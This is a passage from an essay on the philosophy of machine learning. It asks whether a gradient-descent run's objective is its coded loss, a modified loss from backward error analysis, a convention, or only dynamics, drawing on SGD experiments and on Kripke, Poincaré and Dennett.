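At h = 0.2, the fixed modified loss predicts better than the flow on E. At h = 0.05 it predicts worse, because its curvature in y is still 5.6, which corrects for steps four times as large as those being taken. The two are equally accurate at about h = 0.077. Recomputing the modified loss with the formula at h = 0.05 reduces the curvature to 4.4 and predicts better than either. But we can't use the formula at a new learning rate without knowing E, because E appears in it.

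Changing the batch size also changes the penalty in the formula. If the program draws one example at a time, its steps vary, but their average from any given point is still −h∇E. The penalty becomes the average of the squared minibatch gradients, which in this example is twice as large as the full-batch penalty. Changing the optimiser can alter the penalty even more, since momentum can multiply it many times over and Adam can reverse its sign.

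If new data change the second example's loss to 4(y − 1)², the program heads for (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), and the old E no longer predicts the run. Editing the loss code has the same effect. In both cases, it is still accurate to say that the program averages the coded loss over whatever examples it has and then descends the result.

| Change | E, with its step rule | Flow on the fixed modified loss | Flow on the formula | ½(x² + y²), with its metric |
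|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced parameters | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| New starting point | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Learning rate | Holds | Fails | Holds if h is small | Holds |
| Batch size | Holds on average | Fails | Needs a new penalty | Holds on average |
| Optimiser | Needs the new rule | Fails | Needs a new penalty | Needs the new rule |
| Data | Needs a new E | Fails | Needs a new E | Needs a new loss |
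| Loss code | Needs a new E | Fails | Needs a new E | Needs a new loss |

No fixed function of the parameters stays correct under every change, so the criterion has to apply to recipes for constructing the function. The recipe for E needs only the data and the loss code, while the recipe for a modified loss also needs the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser. The last column shows that these tests cannot single out E, because ½(x² + y²) with its metric does as well as E on all of them.

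### Adding the penalty on purpose

The case for treating the modified loss as the objective is stronger if its penalty explains the effects of large learning rates. Networks trained with larger learning rates often do better on new data. But changing the learning rate also changes the stability of the run and how much training a given number of steps provides, so a correlation between learning rate and accuracy doesn't show that the penalty improves accuracy. Researchers have therefore added the penalty directly to the loss and kept the learning rate small.

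Barrett and Dherin treat such runs as a control. They first tried this on their two-parameter model, whose output is ab times its input, with an input of 1, a target of 0.6 and a start at a = 2.8, b = 3.5. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the implicit penalty was negligible, and the explicit one was 10,000 times as strong. The implicit penalty would have been that strong only at a learning rate of 1, at which the run would diverge. The explicit penalty led to a minimum with a smaller a² + b², nearer the flattest part of the valley.

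In a second test, they added the penalty when training a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%. They regard this as an initial demonstration, and note that a lack of improvement would have cast doubt on their claim that the implicit penalty helps.

Smith and colleagues made a closer comparison, also on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide-ResNet for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 examples, without momentum and without reducing the learning rate over time. In some runs, they used the ordinary loss with a range of learning rates. In others, they kept the learning rate at 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, and added λ/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients to the loss. They ran each setting seven times and averaged the five best results.

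Accuracy first rose and then fell as λ increased, as it did when the learning rate increased. The best value was 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, in both cases. We would expect this if the learning rate acts mainly through the penalty. The match is only approximate because the small learning rate adds an implicit penalty, about an eighth as strong as the explicit one at its best setting.

They also tested whether large learning rates still help when the penalty is added explicitly to the loss. With the ordinary loss, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With λ = 2⁻⁶, both rates were 2⁻⁸, so the explicit penalty had removed the separate advantage of a large learning rate on new data.

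The best learning rate and the best λ matched less closely in a second experiment, which trained a simpler network on the Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, but the best λ was 2⁻², eight times as large. A λ of 2⁻⁴ did about as well as the best learning rate, and stronger penalties did better. This may be because large steps destabilise training before the implicit penalty reaches its most useful strength, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

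These results show that the penalty can improve accuracy when the learning rate is held fixed. They don't prove that large learning rates work in the same way, because different causes can have similar effects. The two kinds of run also aren't interchangeable in the running example. One step on E with h = 0.2 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 0.2. Two hundred steps of size 0.001 on the modified loss multiply x by 0.802 but y by 0.325.

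Smith and colleagues did the opposite, weakening the implicit penalty by taking n small steps on each batch before drawing the next. If each step has size α, the total movement per batch is roughly that of a single step of size nα, but the penalty is proportional only to α. An influential theory attributes the benefits of SGD to random noise whose strength depends on nα, so the experiment helps distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the noise.

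With another Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, even though taking 16 steps meant 16 times as many updates. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on α rather than nα. Both results count against the noise theory and agree with the penalty theory. But repeating a batch also reduced the largest stable α, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations contribute to the benefits in some networks.

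The later graph-network experiments by Wang and colleagues also removed part of the penalty, but they changed the number of updates at the same time. They therefore isolate the penalty's effect less well than adding a penalty at a fixed learning rate does.

None of these experiments shows that the modified loss is the objective of an ordinary run. When the penalty is in the code, it is part of the nominal loss, and the program calculates its gradient. Smith and colleagues report that training this way typically takes five to ten times as much compute. An ordinary run has a similar tendency without calculating the penalty's gradient.

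### The part of the program that the updates depend on

The best argument that a run is minimising its nominal loss is that the gradient of that loss is an input to every update. Suppose a program trains on cross-entropy and also logs the hinge loss. Both losses may fall throughout the run, but changing the code for the cross-entropy would change the parameters, while changing the code for the hinge loss would change only the log.

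The updates depend on the gradient of the loss rather than its value. Adding 7 to the loss changes none of the steps, so they depend on E only up to an added constant. A programmer could also delete the formula for E and type in its gradient, (x, 4y), without altering a step.

Editing the loss code is also an easy way to redirect the run. *The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers can make it take the vase elsewhere. A ball in a valley isn't, because we would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball settles. A training program is like the robot, because replacing y² with (y − 1)² in one line of code moves the minimum of E from (0, 0) to (0, 1).

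Interventions on the parts of a program can also separate descriptions that every test in the table treats alike. Consider two programs:

1. The first calculates the gradient of E and takes a step of −h times the result.
2. The second calculates the gradient of ½(x² + y²), multiplies its y component by 4 and then takes a step of −h times the result.

The two programs make the same updates from every starting point at every learning rate. Their updates differ if we add the term y to the loss in each program and take one step from (1, 1) with h = 0.2. The first program changes y by −1.0, since the slope in y rises from 4 to 5. The second changes y by −1.6, since the slope rises from 1 to 2 and the program then multiplies it by 4. So the two programs can have different objectives even though their runs were identical before we changed the loss.

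The same approach doesn't work directly for E and its modified loss. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. E and the modified loss aren't independent, because the modified loss is E + (h/4)|∇E|², which can't change while E and h are both held fixed.

However, knowing h and the modified loss may not be enough to recover E. With h = 0.2, curvatures of 4 and −14 in the y direction both become 5.6 in the modified loss, but gradient descent shrinks y in the first case and makes it grow in the second. E therefore contains information about the updates that the modified loss lacks, although the formula is unreliable when the curvature is as large as 14.

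### Which conditions count as incidental?

This argument may be circular. We counted it against the fixed modified loss when it no longer predicted the run after the learning rate changed. E also failed when the data changed, but we recalculated it and carried on. A defender of modified losses can ask why we shouldn't also recalculate the modified loss for a new learning rate. The natural answer is that the data help to define the objective while the learning rate is only a means of reaching it, but this already assumes that the nominal loss is the objective.

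Holding other conditions fixed favours other functions. In the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, a small network has a whole curve of settings that minimise the average loss, and SGD drifts along the curve to one of two points. If we keep the learning rate and batch size fixed but let the starting point and the random draws of data vary, we can predict where repeated runs will end up from the loss with the added penalty. From the nominal loss, we can predict only that they will end up somewhere on the curve.

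Someone who chose the learning rate h for its effect on the result might well regard it as part of the objective. We readily count the strength λ of an explicit penalty as part of the objective, and a programmer can likewise tune h to adjust the strength of the implicit penalty.

The position of a line in the code may not settle the matter either. One program adds the penalty ¼(x² + y²) to E. Another uses E unchanged, but its optimiser shrinks both parameters by 10% at each step before subtracting h∇E. With h = 0.2, both programs go from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.1), and their parameters remain equal at every later step. If we switch both to an optimiser that doesn't shrink the parameters, the penalty remains in the first program but disappears from the second. Under the rule that changing the optimiser doesn't change the objective, the two programs therefore have different objectives, although the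 programmer may have had no reason to prefer one version.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method is relative in a similar way, because whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. If the model omits the true utility, the method labels the variables that directly influence that utility as utilities instead.

Enlarging the system can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on cross-entropy because this usually gives accurate classifiers, and would change the loss if cross-entropy stopped doing so. Low cross-entropy is the end if we consider the program alone, but it is a means to accuracy if we include the researcher in the system, just as the mouse's position is a means to the cheese.

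The best reply is that these choices aren't equally arbitrary. Most training programs have separate settings for the loss and the learning rate, and we can change either without touching the other. That separation doesn't depend on how anyone describes the program. We also use E to predict what happens after each kind of change, while we have to derive the penalty again from E. Anyone who wants to predict the effects of a wide range of interventions therefore has a reason to start with E.

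The reply is convincing for plain gradient descent, where the loss and the optimiser are clearly separate. It is weaker for the program that shrinks its parameters, because the optimiser does the shrinking and a loss could do it instead. The reply also assumes that we want to predict the effects of changing the settings. Someone who only wants to know where SGD will settle at a fixed learning rate has less reason to care how the prediction would change at a different one.

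### Can dispositions settle which rule a program follows?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when dropped. The proposal that a program's objective is whatever would predict its behaviour under new conditions is a claim about dispositions. Saul Kripke raised a problem for claims of this kind in 1982, when discussing what it is to follow a rule.

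Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a sceptic who suggests that, until now, the person used "plus" to mean "quaddition", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions. The sceptic is challenging the common-sense view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that what we meant by a word in the past determines how to use it correctly now.

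As Reiland puts it, the sceptic challenges us to explain what it is for an expression to have one meaning rather than another. This challenge would remain even if the evidence were complete, because someone who knew every past fact about the person would still have to say which fact makes addition the rule they were following.

An obvious answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. For a training program, the corresponding rival to E is a function that equals E wherever any run has been and differs from it elsewhere. We can start a run where the two functions differ and observe what the program does. Unlike the person's past answers, the program's dispositions rule out many such functions.

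But *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a teaching handout, lists the objection that dispositions cover only finitely many cases, whereas addition covers infinitely many. A program's dispositions are also limited, because in the common 32-bit format no parameter can exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Two losses that differ only beyond that value are equally consistent with everything the program could do in that format, from any starting point.

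Errors cause a further problem. Suppose the program descends E from (1, 1) in 32-bit arithmetic with h = 10⁻⁸. By its rule, x should fall by 10⁻⁸ and y by 4 × 10⁻⁸. The nearest number below 1 that the format can store is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so x doesn't move and y falls by 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the program's rule is simply whatever it is disposed to do, we can't say, as we would like to, that it is descending E and making rounding errors, because it is following a different rule perfectly.

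One reply appeals to what the program would do under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and exact arithmetic. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already assuming that the rule is E. Other philosophers appeal to what a thing is for. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002) draws on several dispositional theories, including those of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, to develop a functional view meant to handle both finitude and error. On such a view, the rounding is a mistake because the programmer wrote the code to calculate a step on E. This supplies a standard of correctness, but the standard comes from the programmer, and the sceptic can ask the same question about what the programmer meant.

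For programs, a more modest reply that stays closer to experiment is to leave the loss code alone and change the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, x does fall by 10⁻⁸, to within a tiny error, and more precise formats bring the step even closer to −h∇E. This is a reason to treat rounding as one part of the machine interfering with a calculation in another. But we are then choosing to treat the number format as incidental, which is the same kind of choice as treating the learning rate as incidental, and no sequence of finite formats reaches exact arithmetic.

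Kripke's problem doesn't help us choose between E and its modified loss, because a sceptic can invent a variant of either function that matches it in every case so far but differs elsewhere. The dispute between E and the modified loss concerns learning rates and batch sizes that we can try.

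## Is the objective a fact about training or a convention?

Whatever learning rate or starting point we try, E = ½(x² + 4y²) with ordinary distance and ½(x² + y²) with a suitably stretched distance predict the same steps. Someone who calls E the objective is therefore either reporting some further fact about the process or choosing a way to describe it. There are five main positions on what the objective is:

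- It is the nominal loss, because the program uses its gradient.
- It is whichever function gives the most useful compact description of the run.
- It is a class of equivalent functions, with no privileged member.
- It is a convention, which we choose together with a measure of distance and a time scale.
- There isn't one, because the process has only dynamics.

Philosophers have argued about similar choices in physics and decision theory, and their arguments help to separate these positions.

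### Trading geometry against forces

In 1902 Henri Poincaré described an imaginary world inside a sphere that is hottest at the centre and cools towards absolute zero at the edge. Everything in it shrinks with the cold in the same proportion. A rod that is one metre long at the centre is 0.75 metres long halfway to the edge and 0.19 metres long nine-tenths of the way. The inhabitants can't detect this, because their rulers shrink too, and light bends to match. They never reach the edge, and their measurements fit a non-Euclidean geometry. We can say that space is Euclidean and temperature distorts bodies, or that bodies keep their size and space is non-Euclidean. Poincaré thought that this choice was a convention, adopted for convenience.

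Hans Reichenbach later used the term "universal forces" for influences that act on all materials alike and that nothing can block. If we agree to set them to zero, measurements determine the geometry, but that agreement is a convention. According to Norton's *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), neither Reichenbach nor his critics thought the rival accounts described different facts. Reichenbach concluded that geometry is conventional, and his critics that universal forces are artificial.

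A conventionalist about objectives can argue the same way. The motion (−x, −4y) determines only a combination of loss and distance, so we have to agree on a measure of distance before we can name the loss. We also have to agree on a time scale to choose between E and 2E. But some facts don't depend on these conventions. For example, no metric makes this motion descend −E.

This is a good account of what an investigator can say from the motion alone, but it faces a problem once we read the program's code. Poincaré's heat acts on everything, whereas a factor of 4 in an optimiser acts only on the gradient that the loss code supplies. We can detect the factor by adding a term in y to the loss, because the optimiser multiplies the slope of the new term by 4 as well. A distortion that we can isolate in this way isn't a universal force. The conventionalist can reply that we have changed the program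 and that the original motion is as ambiguous as before. That is true, but the convention then concerns only how we describe the motion, and it leaves open what the program does.

### When are two descriptions one theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two ways evidence can fail to settle which theory is right. First, when a prediction fails, we may not know which assumption is wrong. For example, if a candidate loss mispredicts a run, the error could be in the metric or the learning rate rather than the loss. Second, the same evidence may support two rival theories equally well, as it seems to with E and ½(x² + y²).

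Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes rival theories that fit the data collected so far from rivals that share every observable consequence. He argues that we can always construct a rival of the first kind, but have no reason to regard it as equally well supported. Functions built to fit a single recorded run are of the first kind, because they would usually fail to fit a second run from a different starting point. E and ½(x² + y²), each with its own metric, agree on every run of plain gradient descent, so Worrall's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

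Norton argues that pairs like this may not be rivals. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, we need a manageable description of those consequences, which usually comes from a theory's own structure. A short proof is therefore likely to work only if the two structures are very similar. If we can convert each into the other without losing anything, they are probably two versions of one theory. If one has extra structure, and the other has the same observable consequences without it, the extra structure probably represents nothing physical. The proof for our pair takes one line, since multiplying the slope y by 4 gives 4y. By Norton's argument, the division of the motion into a loss and a metric is a strong candidate for superfluous structure. He stresses that nothing forces us to accept this, and mentions that Lorentz still believed in an undetectable state of rest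 long after Einstein had done without it.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave nearly the opposite reply to underdetermination in 1991. They argued that we can't say two distinct theories will never differ in their observable consequences, because what counts as observable changes over time, and so do the background assumptions scientists use to make predictions (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, 2010). They also pointed out that evidence can support a claim that doesn't imply it. For example, seeing one black crow supports the claim that the next crow will be black. Similarly, if most training programs we have read differentiate a loss and subtract the result, that supports the claim that a program we haven't read does the same, even though the rival account predicts its steps equally well.

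Frost-Arnold and Magnus take a middle position. Their evidence that we should sometimes treat rival theories as one comes from Einstein. In Maxwell's theory, as physicists understood it before 1905, a magnet moving near a wire at rest creates an electric field around the magnet. If the wire moves and the magnet is at rest, no such field appears, but there is an electromotive force in the wire. The current is the same in both cases. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation, which required him to give up the idea of absolute rest.

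The view that the objective is a class of functions makes a similar move by giving up the idea that a loss has an absolute scale. But Frost-Arnold and Magnus say that no rule determines when such a move is right. They suggest that we shouldn't merge rival theories if we have evidence that future observations will distinguish them, or if the extra features of one help scientists develop the theory.

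An instrument that detects absolute rest is a remote possibility in physics, but in training, someone can often identify the objective by reading the code. Distinguishing between objectives can also be useful when the training method may change. For full-batch descent, we lose little by treating cross-entropy and perplexity as the same objective, but anyone who plans to add minibatches or a penalty on large weights has a reason to keep them separate.

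Another approach is to look for a general test of when two formulations express the same theory. In *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, Magnus discusses W. V. Quine's proposal that they do if we can turn one into the other by reinterpreting its terms. For example, if we swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, we would have the same physics, oddly worded. Descent on E and ascent on −E pass this test, because we only have to exchange "loss" with "reward" and "down" with "up". Magnus argues that the test gives the wrong answer in other important cases, and considers whether to rely on the judgements of working scientists instead. That would be of limited help here, because researchers disagree about whether to say that training minimises the modified loss.

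### Does being describable as a maximiser make something one?

Decision theorists have theorems about when we can describe someone as maximising a quantity. A typical one proves that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, then we can represent the person as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. The probability function in this representation is unique, and the utility function is unique up to its zero and unit. The theorem that lets us represent a motion as steepest descent on any of its strict Lyapunov functions has the same form, but it narrows down the function less, because many may qualify.

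Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that representation theorems reveal what a person believes or wants. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that these theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct are the person's degrees of belief.

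Suppose a program differentiates ½(x² + y²) and multiplies the y component of the gradient by 4 before each descent step. We can represent its steps as Euclidean gradient descent on E = ½(x² + 4y²), even though E appears nowhere in the program's calculation.

Meacham and Weisberg then present a dilemma. If we make the factual claim that the constructed utilities are people's desires, it conflicts with behaviour such as driving three extra miles for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, when the trip costs more than it saves. We could protect the claim by saying that the driver loves bargains, but utility would then be merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". If we instead define a person's utilities as whatever the theorem constructs, everyone to whom the theorem applies maximises expected utility by definition, and saying that they do tells us nothing about their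 desires in the ordinary sense.

The same dilemma applies to objectives. If a run's objective is any function that the run descends under some metric, then "the run descends its objective" is true by definition, and once we have chosen the loss, the metric is just whatever accounts for the rest of the motion. If the objective is supposed to be a feature of the training process itself, a representation theorem isn't enough to establish it.

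The best argument for identifying the objective with the nominal loss E is that E has a place in the program that its rivals lack. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a general account of what it takes for a system to carry out a particular computation. The account relies on causal abstraction, which roughly requires that changing a quantity in the high-level description has the same effects as changing the corresponding part of the system. The program that differentiates E has a part that corresponds to E's gradient, and changing that part changes the steps as the description predicts.

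This position is hardest to defend for programs whose coded loss isn't what anyone would say they minimise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and training uses REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual code draws an answer, sets the loss to minus the log-probability of that answer times the reward, and differentiates this loss with the drawn answer held fixed. The average gradient is that of −p, so p tends to rise. But the average coded loss is −p log p, which increases from 0.23 to 0.37 as the model improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.37. A defender has to say that the objective is −p, the function whose gradient the code estimates, even though the code never states it. That seems right, but it means the line labelled "loss" doesn't always give the objective.

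### Should we keep only what all the descriptions share?

Lyle Zynda treats the non-uniqueness of degrees of belief much as the class view treats the non-uniqueness of losses. Suppose we replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, or with infinity if p is 1. For a fair coin, heads and tails each change from ½ to 0, while "heads or tails" changes from 1 to infinity. The new numbers break the rules of probability, but they put all propositions in the same order and, with a suitable decision rule, fit the same preferences. Zynda concludes that only the features common to all such representations are real. On this view, someone can think A is more likely than B, but not by any particular amount.

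Meacham and Weisberg object that the amounts of confidence matter. You would hardly hesitate if you had to bet a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien. You might have to think if the choice was between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps explain how long you take, and the order alone can't explain it.

The amounts matter for losses too. Gradient descent on E diverges at h = 0.6 because E curves too sharply in the y direction. The order of E's values can't explain this, since E² has the same order but zero curvature at the minimum. A defender of the class view could respond by making each member of the class a pair, a loss with its learning-rate schedule. For an increasing transformation with a positive slope, curvature times learning rate at the minimum is then the same for every pair, which repairs the explanation.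 But the pairs have the rule for the steps in common, so a defender who accepts only what they share is close to saying that training has dynamics but no objective.

That last position has the advantage of covering every process. When two networks train together on separate losses, their joint motion may not be steepest descent on any function, but we can still describe how they move. The position also avoids disputes that no training run could settle.

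The difficulty with calling the objective a convention is that we usually need the loss to work out the dynamics. Nobody can list the velocity at every point in a space with a billion dimensions, so we calculate it from the loss, the data and the update rule, and recalculate it when the data change. Norton accuses some rival theories of "gratuitous impoverishment". One holds that the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils in place. Its supporters need ordinary geology to work out which fossils to expect, and then deny the ancient past that geology describes. Deriving every prediction from the loss and then denying that the loss has any role in training looks like the same mistake. The comparison is a little unfair to someone who agrees with defenders of the nominal loss that the program calculates a gradient, and objects only to the word "objective".

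### Compact descriptions and real patterns

The economists Dekel and Lipman judge representation theorems by whether they help with prediction and understanding, rather than by whether they describe someone's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett combined the two standards in *Real Patterns* (1991). His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid, and we can predict a great deal by following them instead of individual cells. He thinks that gliders are real because describing the grid in terms of them is so efficient, and that beliefs and desires are real for the same reason. He also thinks that if two interpretations of someone made equally good sense of that person's behaviour, no deeper fact would decide between them.

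Applied to training, this view implies that the objective is whatever function best compresses the record of the run. Recording a billion parameters at each of a million steps, at 32 bits each, takes about 4 petabytes. If the training data take up 10 terabytes, the data, code and random seed together are about 400 times smaller than that record, and they reproduce it exactly if the arithmetic is repeatable. The code contains the nominal loss, so the best compression that keeps every detail uses that loss.

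If we accept some error, a different function may be better. To predict only where runs settle in a valley, we may need just a formula for the valley and a penalty that picks out a point on it. A follower of Dennett can accept both patterns as real in the same run. This is an attractive way to explain why modified losses are useful without calling them illusions. But it doesn't give a run a single objective, because the best function depends on how much error we tolerate. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that an approximation is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction does better, a test that the first modified loss fails at the edge of stability.

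Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully translate its states into that pattern. Reading E's gradient from a program that calculates it takes almost no translation, whereas a function patched together from a recorded path may require a copy of the whole record. The criterion is less useful for ruling out ½(x² + y²), because the translation only has to divide one number by 4.

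### Is the simplest function the objective?

It is hard to break ties like this by choosing the simplest function, because which function looks simplest can depend on the language used to describe it. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" illustrates the problem. As Norton states it, something is grue if it is green and we examine it before some future time T, or if it is blue and we don't. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" looks simpler because its definition doesn't refer to a time. But suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which means blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would refer to a time.

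Losses have the same problem. In x and y, the loss ½(x² + y²) looks simpler than E. But in x and v = 2y, E becomes ½(x² + v²), while the other loss becomes ½(x² + ¼v²). If we also count the metric, the two descriptions in x and y are about equally long, because one has a 4 in the loss and the other has a ¼ in the measure of distance. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar tie between pairs of planners and rewards.

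Choosing the simplest function doesn't identify the right one, even where the candidates clearly differ. For the run that stays on the x axis, the saddle ½x² − 2y² fits as well as E does, and its formula is just as short.

The training code could supply the language in which to measure length, but the choice of language can affect which function is shortest. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. They proved that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which doesn't depend on the object. This amount is the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which might be thousands of characters. A rival function that needs petabytes of recorded path to define it is therefore longer than E in any ordinary language. But E and its close rivals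 differ by only a few characters, so changing the language can reverse their order.

The length of real code is arbitrary in the same way. In a library that supplies cross-entropy as a function, perplexity takes slightly more code to write because the programmer has to take an exponential. The order would reverse in a library that supplied perplexity, since cross-entropy would then need an extra logarithm. Deleting a logging routine also makes a program shorter without affecting what it minimises.

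The training code is special because the computer runs it, not because of its length. If we prefer E for that reason, we are using a causal fact about the program and no longer need simplicity. Norton similarly regards appeals to simplicity in science generally as a blunt way of using facts we already know about the case. We know how people usually write training programs, and this knowledge is probably the main reason E strikes us as the simpler hypothesis.

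### Explanation by a nearby problem

Fillion and Moir (2018) offer a philosophical defence of backward error analysis, the method that produces modified losses. In *Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective*, they argue that backward error and conditioning, two ideas from the study of numerical error, account for key aspects of how we explain physical patterns.

Suppose someone gives 1.414 as the square root of 2. The answer is wrong by about 0.0002. But it is the exact square root of 1.999396, so we can also say the person solved a slightly different problem perfectly. The difference between the two problems, about 0.0006, is the backward error. Conditioning is how much the answer changes when the problem changes a little. If we know the original number only to within 0.001, 1.414 is as good an answer as the exact square root of 2.

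Fillion and Moir claim that this method gives an objective criterion for which neighbouring models, including idealised ones, are "just as good as the exact one". They also hold that abstraction is essential to explanation, and that the method can be used to determine whether a particular abstraction is relevant and justified. Simon Fraser University, where Fillion works, says he treats backward error analysis as more than a numerical method. *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error* (Fillion, 2023) also counts machine learning as a kind of scientific computing, so the ideas should carry over to training.

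E and its full-batch modified loss both have their minimum at (0, 0), so either model will do if we only want to know where a stable run ends. The modified loss matters in the small network that Arditi and colleagues studied. The end point there is badly conditioned, because even a very weak penalty decides where on the curve of minima a long run will settle. A model that leaves out the penalty is therefore worse at predicting the end point than one that includes it.

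This supports using the modified loss in explanations, but it doesn't make that loss the objective. In numerical analysis, the goal is usually to solve the smooth problem, and the discrete steps approximate it. In training, the discrete steps are the process, and the smooth flow is a model that theorists introduced later. If several neighbouring models serve a purpose equally well, success at that purpose can't single out one of them.

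### What "SGD prefers flat minima" would mean

A minimum is flat if its curvatures are small, so that the loss rises slowly around it. Researchers often say that SGD prefers flat minima. This claim means something different under each of the five positions, and different evidence is relevant to each meaning.

| Position | What the sentence claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss | The step rule and minibatch noise tend to take runs to the flatter of equally good minima | Changing the learning rate and batch size makes no difference to flatness at a given loss |
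| Compact description | A flatness term improves predictions by enough to justify the added length | The shorter description predicts new runs equally well |
| Class of functions | Runs tend towards minima that are flatter for every function in the class | Functions in the class disagree about which minimum is flatter |
| Convention | Runs tend towards low curvature under a stated metric | Under that metric, runs end at sharp minima just as often |
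| Only dynamics | Runs end at flat minima more often than a stated baseline predicts | The end points match the baseline |

On the class view, saying that one minimum is flatter than another may not always have a definite meaning. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 2, and another has a loss of 1 and a curvature of 3. If we replace the loss L with log(L + 0.1), the curvatures become 20 and about 2.7, so the second minimum is now the flatter one. For full-batch descent, where changing the learning rate can offset this transformation, only minima with equal losses can be compared. For ordinary SGD, the class contains only positive linear transformations, which multiply all curvatures by the same number and so don't change which minimum is flatter.

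Someone who accepts only dynamics can still test the sentence, but counting the SGD runs that end in flat basins isn't enough. Flat basins are often wide, so many starting points may lead to them under any descent method. The count has to be compared with a carefully chosen baseline, such as gradient flow on the average loss from the same starting points. If gradient flow reaches a flat minimum from 70% of those points, SGD adds almost nothing if it does so from 71%, but a good deal if it does so from 95%.

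The choice of metric can also reverse the result. In the network with weights w₁ and w₂, the curvature across the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so it is about 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), although the network computes the same function at both points. SGD drifts to (1, 1) if it starts with positive weights, which fits the claim that it prefers flat minima. If the programmer instead stores a = w₁/10 and b = 10w₂, the loss has the same form in a and b because ab = w₁w₂, so SGD drifts to a = b = 1. In the original coordinates this is (10, 0.1), the sharper of the two points.

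In both programs, SGD drifts towards points that are flat in the coordinates the program stores. A conventionalist can also describe both correctly by stating a metric for each, but a metric we fix without looking at the program gets one of them wrong. For this claim, then, the right measure of distance depends on how the program works, not on convention.
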